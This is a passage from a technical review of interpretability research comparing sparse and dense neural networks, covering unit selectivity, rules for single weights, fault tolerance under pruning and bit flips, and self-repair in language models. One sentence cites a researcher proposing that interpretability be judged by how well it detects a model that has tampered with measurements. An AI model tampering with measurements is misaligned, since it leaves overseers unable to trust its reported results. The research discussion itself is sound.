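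The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers displayed a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

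*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found no sign that showing people fewer inputs helped them tell which model was more accurate. The results show that a simpler presentation can help people predict what a model will do without helping them catch its mistakes. This may not apply to experts studying sparse networks, because these participants saw formulas or lists of inputs, and most researchers who read circuits have far more training and time.

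For sparse networks, "easier to understand" has mostly meant easier to describe: a circuit has fewer parts, or a short label predicts when a neuron fires. Gao and colleagues went further by using a bracket-counting circuit to predict particular errors, but this is a single hand-picked case. Researchers have yet to show that people with access to a sparse model catch more of its mistakes than people with an equally capable dense one. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, has since come to doubt that anyone can fully and faithfully explain models beyond toy size. He argues that this makes Redwood Research's faithfulness scores less important, and that researchers should judge work on a model's internals by how much it helps with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements.

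## Whether the readable parts carry more of the load

If the parts of a network that a person can read are also the parts that matter most, making a network easier to read would tend to make it depend on fewer parts. If readability and importance are unrelated, a developer could in principle make a network readable without concentrating its function, but a researcher could also spend months on readable parts that hardly matter. Super weights show that a part can be crucial without representing anything a person could name. It is less clear whether readable parts are usually important, which researchers first debated in image classifiers.

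### Selective units in image classifiers

A unit that responds to only one class of image, such as cats, looks easy to read. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured this property with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. If a unit averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

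The index captures only one kind of readability, selectivity for a single class. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit with an activation of 6 on every animal and 0 on every vehicle detects animals perfectly but scores only 0.29, because it responds to five of the other nine classes as strongly as it does to cats.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and compared the rise in loss with the unit's selectivity. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, where 1 means more selective units always matter more and 0 means no relationship. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

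Some of the negative correlation may come from differences between early and later layers. Early layers were less selective, and deleting their units did more harm, so pooling all the layers could give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within a layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they still found a negative relationship in the early layers but none in the later ones.

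In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues connect this result to how well networks handle new images. They trained 200 networks with the same layout on CIFAR-10 and deleted units in random order. The five networks that did best on new images kept their accuracy through more deletions than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised random labels also lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, made networks less selective and more robust to these deletions. From these results, Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them may mislead researchers about how a network works.

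Dependence on single directions, as measured by random deletion, is different from concentration of function in a few units. A network that memorises its training data uses most of its units for something, so almost any deletion reduces its performance. A network that kept its whole function in ten of its 1,000 units would be far more concentrated, but deleting 50 units at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. The result therefore doesn't show that concentrated networks generalise badly.

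### Damage to a few classes

Overall accuracy averages over every class, so it can hide severe damage to one of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Together, those two falls lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points, because each class is one of 365.

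Many units behaved like the bed unit. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest drop would be partly due to chance, but when Zhou and colleagues deleted random combinations of units as a control, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy.

Deleting a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. So a selective unit can be a single point of failure for a narrow task even when deleting it barely changes overall accuracy.

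Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how few units a class depends on. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of another place classifier by importance for one class, ski resorts, and tested the ranking on new images. The top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The score is for telling ski resorts from all other places, with chance at 50%:

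| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing each class's own top 20 produced the same pattern in the other classes, with an average score of 53.0%.

Bau and colleagues also scored how well each unit matches a concept, using the same kind of overlap between image regions as Frankle and Bau. The units that matched a concept best tended to be among the most important for many classes, while units that were important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This is compatible with what Morcos and colleagues found, although it looks like the opposite. Like the animal detector above, a tree detector matches a concept well but has low class selectivity, because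 it helps to recognise parks, forests and ski resorts. However, the concept score favours common objects, and a unit that detects something without a label in the researchers' list of 1,825 concepts would look uninterpretable.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing whether a layer with more readable units also concentrates its information in fewer of them. They retrained their network with 50% dropout in the last convolutional layer. Deleting any one unit then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, which means the layer had spread its information about each class more evenly. But far fewer of its units matched a labelled concept.

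The evidence comes from only one kind of network. That network also lost about 2 points of accuracy, and the layer below became more concentrated, possibly compensating for the change. In experiments by Filan and colleagues, dropout also made the wiring of small classifiers more modular, so the same technique can make wiring easier to divide into modules and individual units harder to interpret.

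### Training networks to be less selective

Deleting units from a trained network is a flawed test of whether selectivity matters. The network learned to work with those units in place, and other units may duplicate what they do. Later layers may also compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. A selective unit could therefore look unimportant even if selectivity is essential.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

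total loss = prediction loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. Selectivity is averaged first over the units in each layer and then across layers, so that large layers don't dominate.

In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, the penalty on selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was about the same as without the penalty when selectivity was 0.12, and it fell further and further as selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and a drop by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong setting cut it to about 25%.

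The penalty could move selectivity into combinations of units instead of removing it. For example, if one unit carries a cat signal plus a dog signal and another carries the cat signal minus the dog signal, neither is very selective, but their sum responds only to cats. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, so most of the reduction was real. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the penalty may only have moved selectivity out of single units there.

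This is stronger evidence than ablation that networks can perform well without class-selective units, since these networks never came to depend on them, but it is weaker evidence about which parts an ordinary network relies on. A network that could have learned to perform well without selective units may still rely on them once it has them. The experiment also didn't test whether people found the less selective networks harder to understand. Those networks could still contain many units that detect trees or animals.

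In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report that lower class selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on naturally degraded images from 13.5% to 17% but made the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The importance of selective units also changes during training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger network, ResNet-50, as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity in the early and middle layers jumped during the first pass through the data and fell back over the next few. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed accuracy throughout training, but starting the penalty after the first pass made little difference. They conclude that selective units in these layers are left over from a stage when training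 depended on them.

In the early and middle layers of the finished network, deleting the most selective units did less damage than deleting random ones, but in the last group of layers it did more. Selective units near the output are therefore more likely to matter to the whole task than those near the input.

### Rules for single weights

All of these experiments concern units in image classifiers that nobody had trained to have sparse weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, instead looks at single weights in language models, and compares sparse models with dense ones. The method tries to describe when a weight matters:

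1. Set the weight to zero and run the model over a body of text. Record how much the predictions change at each token, and how much the average loss rises.
2. Collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens on either side of each. Give them to a second language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule in the paper is "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
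3. Score each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

The two scores are:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

inverse = 1 − (L_not − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

L_full is the full model's loss, and L_removed is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_rule is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies, and L_not is the loss with the weight present only where it doesn't. Suppose L_full is 2.000 and L_removed is 2.010. If L_rule is 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If L_not is 2.009, the inverse is 0.1.

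A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that applied everywhere would score perfectly without explaining anything. In the paper's worked examples, recovery and inverse add up to almost exactly 1, as expected if a weight's effect at one token barely influences other tokens. The inverse therefore adds little, and the limit on breadth is the main safeguard against vague rules. That limit is loose, since a rule that applied to 40% of tokens and captured 75% of the effect would pass.

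The best of 100 rules could fit the original text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided the text into 12 slices. They chose a rule on the first slice, tested it on a new one, and then tested it again on ten others. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its average score over those ten slices passes and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get. The figures are percentages of sampled nonzero weights:

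| Model | Original text | One new slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Stricter testing widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. It also showed that the sparse models are less readable than implied by the paper's abstract, which puts the interpretable share at 12% to 31%. On a less strict test, changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

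Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. A much higher share of the sparse model's nonzero weights are readable, but the dense model probably has more readable weights in total. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so if both models have the same total number of weights, including zeros, the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights and roughly eight times as many readable ones. The dense model's readable weights are harder to use, because for each one there are more than 60 that have no reliable rule.

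The rules can reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron would miss. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and the method found separate rules for several of its nine nonzero incoming weights, including rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most rules use a single token. How readable a weight appears depends on what the rules can express. For one weight in the circuit that closes strings, the best rule limited to the current token scored −0.98. When rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best scored 0.83.

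### Unreadable weights and faint ones

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim grouped weights by how much removing them changed the loss, and found that readable weights were most common among those with the largest effects. The sparse models had a substantial number of weights with an effect of at least 0.0001 per token, and about a quarter of these were robustly interpretable. The dense story model had very few weights with effects that large, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none. Readability therefore rose with importance between dense and sparse models as well as within the sparse ones.

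Part of this link probably comes from the method. Both scores divide by the weight's total effect on the loss, so measurement errors matter more when that effect is small. An error of 0.000001 in the loss shifts the recovery score by 0.01 if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0001, but by 1 if removing it raises the loss by only 0.000001. The robust test requires a score that stays high across ten slices, so a weight with a very small effect will usually fail it even if its function is simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that such weights may give too little signal to describe. Drori's sparse model has a neuron that responds to verbs of speech, and 66 of that neuron's 86 incoming weights had effects too small to analyse.

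A weight with a small average effect can still have a large effect on some tokens. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 1 on one token in 100,000 and changes nothing else. The average effect is only 0.00001, but the weight's function could be perfectly clear, like that of the bed detector. The method could easily miss this weight, because a slice of text might not contain the relevant token. A weight that helps on some tokens and hurts on others can also have a large effect on individual predictions and almost none on the average loss.

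Faintness doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because according to the paper, the sparse models had higher rates than the dense ones even among weights with effects of similar size. That comparison is least certain for the largest effects, since the dense models have few weights with effects that large. A large effect also doesn't guarantee that a weight is readable by this method. About three quarters of the high-impact weights in the sparse models failed the test despite their strong signal. Some of them may have functions that short rules about nearby tokens can't express.

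The greater number of high-impact weights in sparse models is also weaker evidence of concentration than it appears, because a model with a fiftieth as many nonzero weights would depend more on each one on average even if it spread function evenly. To show that sparse training concentrates function, researchers would need to compare how unevenly importance is spread across the nonzero weights of models with the same loss, for example by measuring the top 1%'s share of total importance.

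A simple test could estimate how much of the link between readability and importance comes from faint signals. Researchers could take a weight with a known rule, such as the one for "import" and "from", and rerun the method on text with most of the import statements removed. The weight would do the same job, but its average effect would be much smaller. If the method no longer found a reliable rule, the weight's low score would reflect the method's limited sensitivity, and many of the faint weights that now count as unreadable might have simple jobs too.

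## Whether sparse models break more easily when parts are lost

A sparse network has fewer weights, so losing any one of them tends to do more harm, but it also has fewer to lose. Experiments that deliberately damage networks have produced conflicting results about which effect is larger. Much of the conflict comes from how researchers count damage.

### Deleting a share of the weights

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested small networks trained on MNIST. They pruned up to 80% of the weights, smallest first, and retrained each network until its accuracy was back to about 98%. They then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero at random, to imitate memory cells that are stuck at zero. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs after the networks had lost 40% of their remaining weights:

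| Weights pruned beforehand | Accuracy after the loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.4% | 31.1 points |
| 20% | 80.9% | 13.8 points |
| 40% | 93.6% | 1.4 points |
| 60% | 89.1% | 7.0 points |
| 80% | 72.4% | 17.0 points |

When the networks lost 80% of their remaining weights, accuracy fell to between 11% and 13% at every pruning level, close to the 10% expected by chance.

Five runs are too few to establish that moderate pruning made the networks more tolerant of faults or that heavy pruning made no difference, as the results appear to show. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a standard deviation of 31.1 points around an average of 70.4% means that at least one unpruned network fell below 45%. The damage depended heavily on which weights the faults hit. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning didn't significantly increase sensitivity to faults, and they warn against reading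 the trends as precise. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

All the pruned networks had also been trained on adversarial examples. In unpruned networks, this training made accuracy fall at lower fault rates, so pruning might affect networks with ordinary training differently. Dangarikar and Merkel cite a 1991 experiment by Segee and Carter, in which pruning had little effect on how well a network tolerated the loss of a single weight.

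### How the unit of damage can reverse the result

Dangarikar and Merkel removed the same fraction of each network's remaining weights. They could instead have removed the same number of weights from each, which is a much harsher test for a small network. Suppose one model stores 1,000,000 weights and another stores 10,000:

| Comparison | Hits on the large model | Hits on the small model |
|---|---|---|
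| Equal rate: one fault per 10,000 stored weights | 100 on average | 1 on average |
| Equal fraction: 40% of stored weights | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Equal number: one fault each | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that each fault raises the loss by 0.001 in the large model and by 0.05 in the small one, and that the effects of a few faults add up. A single fault then does 50 times as much damage to the small model. But at one fault per 10,000 weights, the large model has 100 faults and the small model has one, so their losses rise by 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The small model is therefore more fragile per fault but more reliable on the same faulty memory. It would be less reliable only if each fault did more than 100 times as much damage to it as to the large model.

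An equal rate and an equal fraction both give the large model 100 times as many hits as the small one, but with an equal rate the number of hits varies by chance. A small model that takes one random hit on average takes none about 37% of the time, whereas deleting a fixed fraction always removes some of its weights. Deleting a fraction as large as 40% also does damage that can't be predicted from the effects of a few hits, because it removes spare weights that would have compensated for each other's loss.

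The same reversal probably applies to the MNIST networks. A network pruned by 80% keeps a fifth of its weights, so losing 40% of those removes as many weights as losing 8% from an unpruned network. Losing 8% would probably do little harm, since the accuracy of the unpruned adversarially trained networks separated clearly from that of ordinary ones only after they had lost about 20%. The heavily pruned networks were therefore probably more fragile per lost weight, even though they look no worse when compared by the fraction of weights lost.

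Comparing models with the same fraction of weights damaged shows how well they would run on unreliable memory, while comparing them with the same number of damaged weights shows how much of a function depends on each weight.

### Flipping bits instead of deleting weights

Faults in ordinary computer memory often flip a bit, which can greatly change a weight's value. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) simulated such faults in small networks trained on digits, clothing, spoken keywords and machine sounds. They gave every bit of every weight the same independent chance of flipping and repeated each test about 100 times. Networks with at least 90% of their weights at zero kept their accuracy at higher fault rates than dense networks of equal stored size.

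Networks of equal size should receive about the same number of bit flips, so the sparse networks' advantage would come from their structure and not from being a smaller target. However, a sparse network also has to store the position of each weight. Bacellar and colleagues count that storage in the size, but they describe flipping bits only in the network's parameters. If no bits were flipped in the stored positions, the sparse networks still received fewer flips.

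Their explanation concerns how errors build up in a unit that adds many inputs together:

expected squared error ∝ k × variance of Δw + k² × (average Δw)²

Here k is the number of active inputs, and Δw is the error that faults add to a weight. Halving k halves the first term and quarters the second. The second term grows faster with k because errors in the same direction add up. This formula describes activation sparsity, while the experiment varied weight sparsity. A similar argument works for weights, since a connection that doesn't exist can't pass on an error. But the formula measures absolute error rather than error relative to the signal, so it doesn't account for the possibility that each remaining weight carries more of the signal.

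The type of fault can also reverse the result, because spreading a function over more weights can protect it against deletions but make it more vulnerable to bit flips. In the earlier example of copying a number through one weight of 1 or ten weights of 0.1, random deletions did more damage to the single-weight version. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.1 into about 3 × 10³⁷ and 1 into infinity. Either change ruins the output, and the ten-weight version is about ten times as likely to suffer one because it has ten times as many weights.

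Dangarikar and Merkel deleted weights and Bacellar and colleagues flipped bits, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Bacellar and colleagues also found that wider networks were more vulnerable to bit flips. With one bit in 100,000 flipped on average, an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 stayed robust. They attribute this to errors accumulating over more inputs. But the number of flipped bits could explain much of the difference, because the wider network stores about 26 million bits and would have about 260 flipped, compared with about 16 in the narrower one.

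### Removing whole channels

Engineers who put networks in cars and satellites often remove entire channels or filters, because many simple chips can't save time by skipping scattered zeros. This leaves a smaller dense network rather than a weight-sparse one. Testing such a network shows what happens when there is less redundancy, but not whether having few connections per unit matters.

In *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) reported that single bit flips did more damage after channel pruning. The same researchers gave fuller figures the next year, in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025). Their networks label each pixel of a driving scene as road, vegetation, sky and so on. They flipped one bit at a time and counted the share of pixels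 whose label changed. The three versions differ in their activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output:

| Activation function | Weights and other parameters before and after pruning | Pixels changed per flip before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 31.14 million → 0.32 million | 4.21% → 6.16% |
| Hard sigmoid | 31.14 million → 1.47 million | 2.30% → 3.36% |
| Sigmoid | 31.14 million → 1.38 million | 2.55% → 2.87% |

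After pruning, the ReLU network was about 1.5 times as sensitive to each flip but had 97 times fewer parameters to hit. Together, these figures suggest that pruning cut the expected damage at an equal fault rate by a factor of about 66. This estimate is rough because the researchers injected similar numbers of faults into each set of parameters, regardless of its size, so their averages don't describe a flip chosen at random from the whole memory. They note that a smaller memory makes hits less likely.

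Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute the greater damage per flip to lost redundancy, but some of it comes from the number format. A parameter between 1 and 2 becomes an invalid number if its highest exponent bit flips. Pruning removes channels with values near zero, so it leaves a larger share of parameters in this range. In the sigmoid network, that share rose from 14.5% to 16.6%, and the damage from flips in the highest exponent bit rose from 17.9% to 20.6%. The larger share could therefore explain most of the increase in damage. In the ReLU network, the damage rose by much more than the share did, so lost redundancy is a better explanation there.

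In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) removed channels from networks that classify satellite images. They did this in ten rounds, retraining after each, until a fifth of the channels remained. They assumed that error-correcting codes protect the main memory, as they can in a spacecraft, and simulated radiation striking the arithmetic circuits. In each test, they flipped one random bit while the network classified an image.

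Pruned networks changed their answers more often per fault, but they needed less than a fifth of the original operations, which shortened their exposure to radiation. With both effects included, the estimated failure rate stayed roughly level for ResNet-18 and fell slightly for MobileNetV2. For ResNet-18, a level rate with a fifth of the exposure implies that each fault had become roughly five times as likely to change the network's answer.

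That estimate assumes a fixed workload of ten images per second, so a faster network spends more time idle. If an operator used the saved time to process more images, the chip would take as many hits per hour as before, and wrong answers would rise per hour but stay about the same per image.

Vinck and colleagues also cite two studies that removed individual connections, which is closer to weight sparsity. Guillemé and colleagues (2025) generally found that pruned networks were more sensitive to each fault. Goldstein and colleagues (2020) took into account that pruned networks perform fewer operations, and concluded that pruning can make a network more reliable. Both conclusions can be true because fewer operations leave fewer chances for a fault, even if each fault has a larger effect.

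### Zeros that stay in memory

All of this assumes that a deleted weight takes up no space. On some hardware, zeros stay in memory and absorb faults. Yuan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping*, considered chips in which each weight sits in its own physical cells. A cell stuck at zero does no harm if its weight is already zero. If s₀ is the share of cells stuck at zero, s₁ is the share stuck at their maximum and R is the share of weights pruned, then:

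share of weights with the wrong value = s₀ × (1 − R) + s₁

If 1.6% of cells are stuck at zero, none are stuck at the maximum and 60% of the weights are pruned, only 0.64% of weights have the wrong value. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy shrank as pruning increased to 60%, then grew again. Yuan and colleagues explain that beyond this point, harmful faults are fewer, but each does so much more damage that the total harm increases, because each remaining weight matters more.

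Pruning doesn't help with cells stuck at their maximum, which turn a zero weight into a large one. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that these faults can be 5.2 times as common as cells stuck at zero. If 1% of cells were stuck at zero and 5.2% at the maximum, pruning 60% of the weights would lower the share of wrong values only from 6.2% to 5.6%. Yuan and colleagues propose storing weights differently to deal with this.

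If a zero weight is stored in ordinary memory as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its highest exponent bit changes it to 2, which creates a strong connection where there was none. Flipping any other bit leaves the value at or extremely close to zero. A weight-sparse model that stores all its zeros therefore has many more places where a fault can do harm than one that stores only its nonzero weights, but each of those faults is much milder than the worst flip in a nonzero weight.

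### Random faults and the worst fault

All of these studies tested random faults. None searched for the part of each network whose loss would do the most damage, then compared the results between sparse and dense versions. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues came closest by mapping which layers and bits were most sensitive, but they chose the individual parameters at random. Bacellar and colleagues suggest that their highest fault rates could represent an attack, but an attacker would choose which bits to flip and could do far more damage with far fewer flips.

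Random tests can easily miss a single point of failure. Suppose a model with 1,000,000 weights and one with 10,000 each have ten critical weights, and losing any one of them destroys the model. If faults hit one in every 10,000 weights at random, the chance of losing a critical weight is about 0.1% for both models. The larger model has more faults, but each is less likely to hit a critical weight. An attacker who knows where the critical weights are can destroy either model with one fault.

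So sparse networks could be more reliable under random faults and still have a worse single point of failure, or the reverse. Super weights show how much damage losing a single weight can do in dense language models. To find out whether sparsity makes the worst such loss more or less damaging, researchers would need to delete the most important weight from sparse and dense models of equal capability, which these fault studies didn't do.

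### How later layers make up for a missing part

Counting weights also leaves out how the rest of a network responds when one part is removed. The main early evidence on self-repair in large language models, where the remaining parts compensate for the missing one, comes from 2023 and 2024.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. Their experiment had three steps:

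1. Run the model normally. Record the logit of its favoured answer, which is the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and how much each layer adds to it directly.
2. Replace the output of one attention layer at the last token with its output on a different prompt. Repeat this with 15 different prompts to average out the noise.
3. Record how much each later layer now adds to the same answer's score.

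If later layers did not respond to the change, the score would fall by the replaced layer's own direct contribution, but it usually fell by much less. In one example, after the researchers replaced attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Later neuron layers, which often lower the score of the favoured answer, also lowered it by less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that had contributed 1 point would appear to contribute only about 0.3.

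An earlier proposal was that models learn to compensate for lost parts because dropout deletes parts of them during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradual training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident and so rewards robustness, but they didn't test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured:

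self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's score.

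Part of the repair is a side effect of layer normalisation and doesn't require any later head or neuron to respond to the loss. Removing a head usually reduces the magnitude of the model's running list of numbers. Normalisation then divides the list by a smaller number, so everything left in it counts for slightly more. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of that, and normalisation multiplies the remaining 14.5 by 1.02. The new score is 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

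Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers, normalisation makes up for an average of around 30% of a removed head's direct contribution. The figure is approximate because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. Replacing a head's output with zeros can make this compensation especially large, since zeros shrink the list of numbers being normalised more than realistic values would.

They also traced some of the repair to neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron often made up for at least 10% of the removed head's contribution. The most helpful neurons varied with the prompt, so no fixed set of neurons served as backups.

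These mechanisms help when a part stops producing output, which is the kind of damage both studies simulated. They might not help when a bit flip makes a number enormous. Normalisation would then add to the damage, because dividing by the inflated size shrinks every other signal.

### Spare parts or released brakes

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that networks appear to repair themselves because some parts always oppose an important part and oppose it less when it weakens, not because backups switch on when it is damaged. To test this, they varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it.

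They asked four dense language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that had a large effect on the answer, then set those neurons to different points on a scale. A value of λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal from a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much other parts of the model helped the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

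contribution = own + γ × λ

For example, a part with own = 0 and γ = −0.3 subtracts 0.3 from the right answer's score in the normal model. When the signal goes to neutral, the part subtracts nothing, and this change of 0.3 looks like a repair. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later parts and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning they opposed the signal, and positive in the other 16. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5, typically to within 9% of each part's range, but the researchers note that a different smooth curve could fit those intermediate points too. They chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

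In Ahmad and colleagues' tests, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited. Rushing and Nanda estimated around 30%, but the figures measure different things because Rushing and Nanda studied the direct contributions of attention heads on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the straight-line account, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three remain unexplained, so the team's claim to have found a single explanation for self-repair seems too strong.

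*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that one source of compensation can run out. The researchers removed ten attention heads that retrieve information, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small dense language model. With each removal, other heads made up for more of the loss, while heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained, so reducing it further could compensate for little more. A model that tolerates the loss of one part may therefore still fail after losing several.

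The same experiment suggests that a backup's response depends on more than its direct connection to the part it opposes. When the researchers blocked only the direct connection from the removed heads to selected backup heads, the backups did not respond. They responded only when the researchers removed the heads' output completely.

If a model still gives the same answer after losing a part, it makes little difference for fragility whether a spare part took over or another part stopped suppressing that answer. The distinction matters a great deal for interpretation, because a researcher who labels a part a "backup" may have missed what it does in the intact model.

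### How redundancy hides the parts that matter

Redundancy protects a function from the loss of any one part, but it also makes the parts that perform the function harder to identify. If either of two parts can perform a function alone, a researcher who deletes them one at a time will rate both as unimportant, even though deleting both destroys the function.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) demonstrates this in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying who receives an object. Earlier work had found three main heads that copy the right name and eight backups. The researchers ranked the model's other 141 heads by importance in two ways and scored how well each ranking picked out the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of deleting each one alone scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the three main heads were gone scored 0.94.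 The 0.60 score means that deleting single heads barely distinguished the backups from the rest. It also means the backups ranked slightly above average overall, although the paper describes them as near the bottom of that ranking.

Self-repair would also distort a comparison between dense and sparse models. Suppose a head adds 1 point to the right answer's score in both, and the dense model makes up for 70% of the loss when the head is deleted, while the sparse model makes up for none. Deleting the head then lowers the right answer's score by 0.3 points in the dense model and 1 point in the sparse one. The sparse model is more fragile to this loss, but a researcher who used the same numbers to judge how much each model normally relies on the head would wrongly conclude that the dense model relies on it much less.

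A tight limit on nonzero weights could help explain why functions seem easier to locate in sparse models. Duplicate mechanisms use up weights, so the limit should discourage them, and deleting the remaining mechanism would then have a clear effect. But sparse training doesn't remove every duplicate. In the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues studied, two layers wrote nearly the same signal. On two of four tasks, Yan and colleagues could delete the parts they had selected from a sparsely trained model with little or no harm. Neither result shows how much later layers compensated. Researchers could measure this by repeating Rushing and Nanda's measurement on a sparse and a dense model with the same loss.

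## Whether shared units make a model fragile to altered inputs

A network can also fail when all its parts are intact if someone alters its input. Dense networks may be more vulnerable to this than sparse ones, because when many features share the same units, small changes to several unimportant features could add up to a large error in an important one. If so, a network with less superposition would be both easier to interpret and harder to fool.

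### How small changes add up

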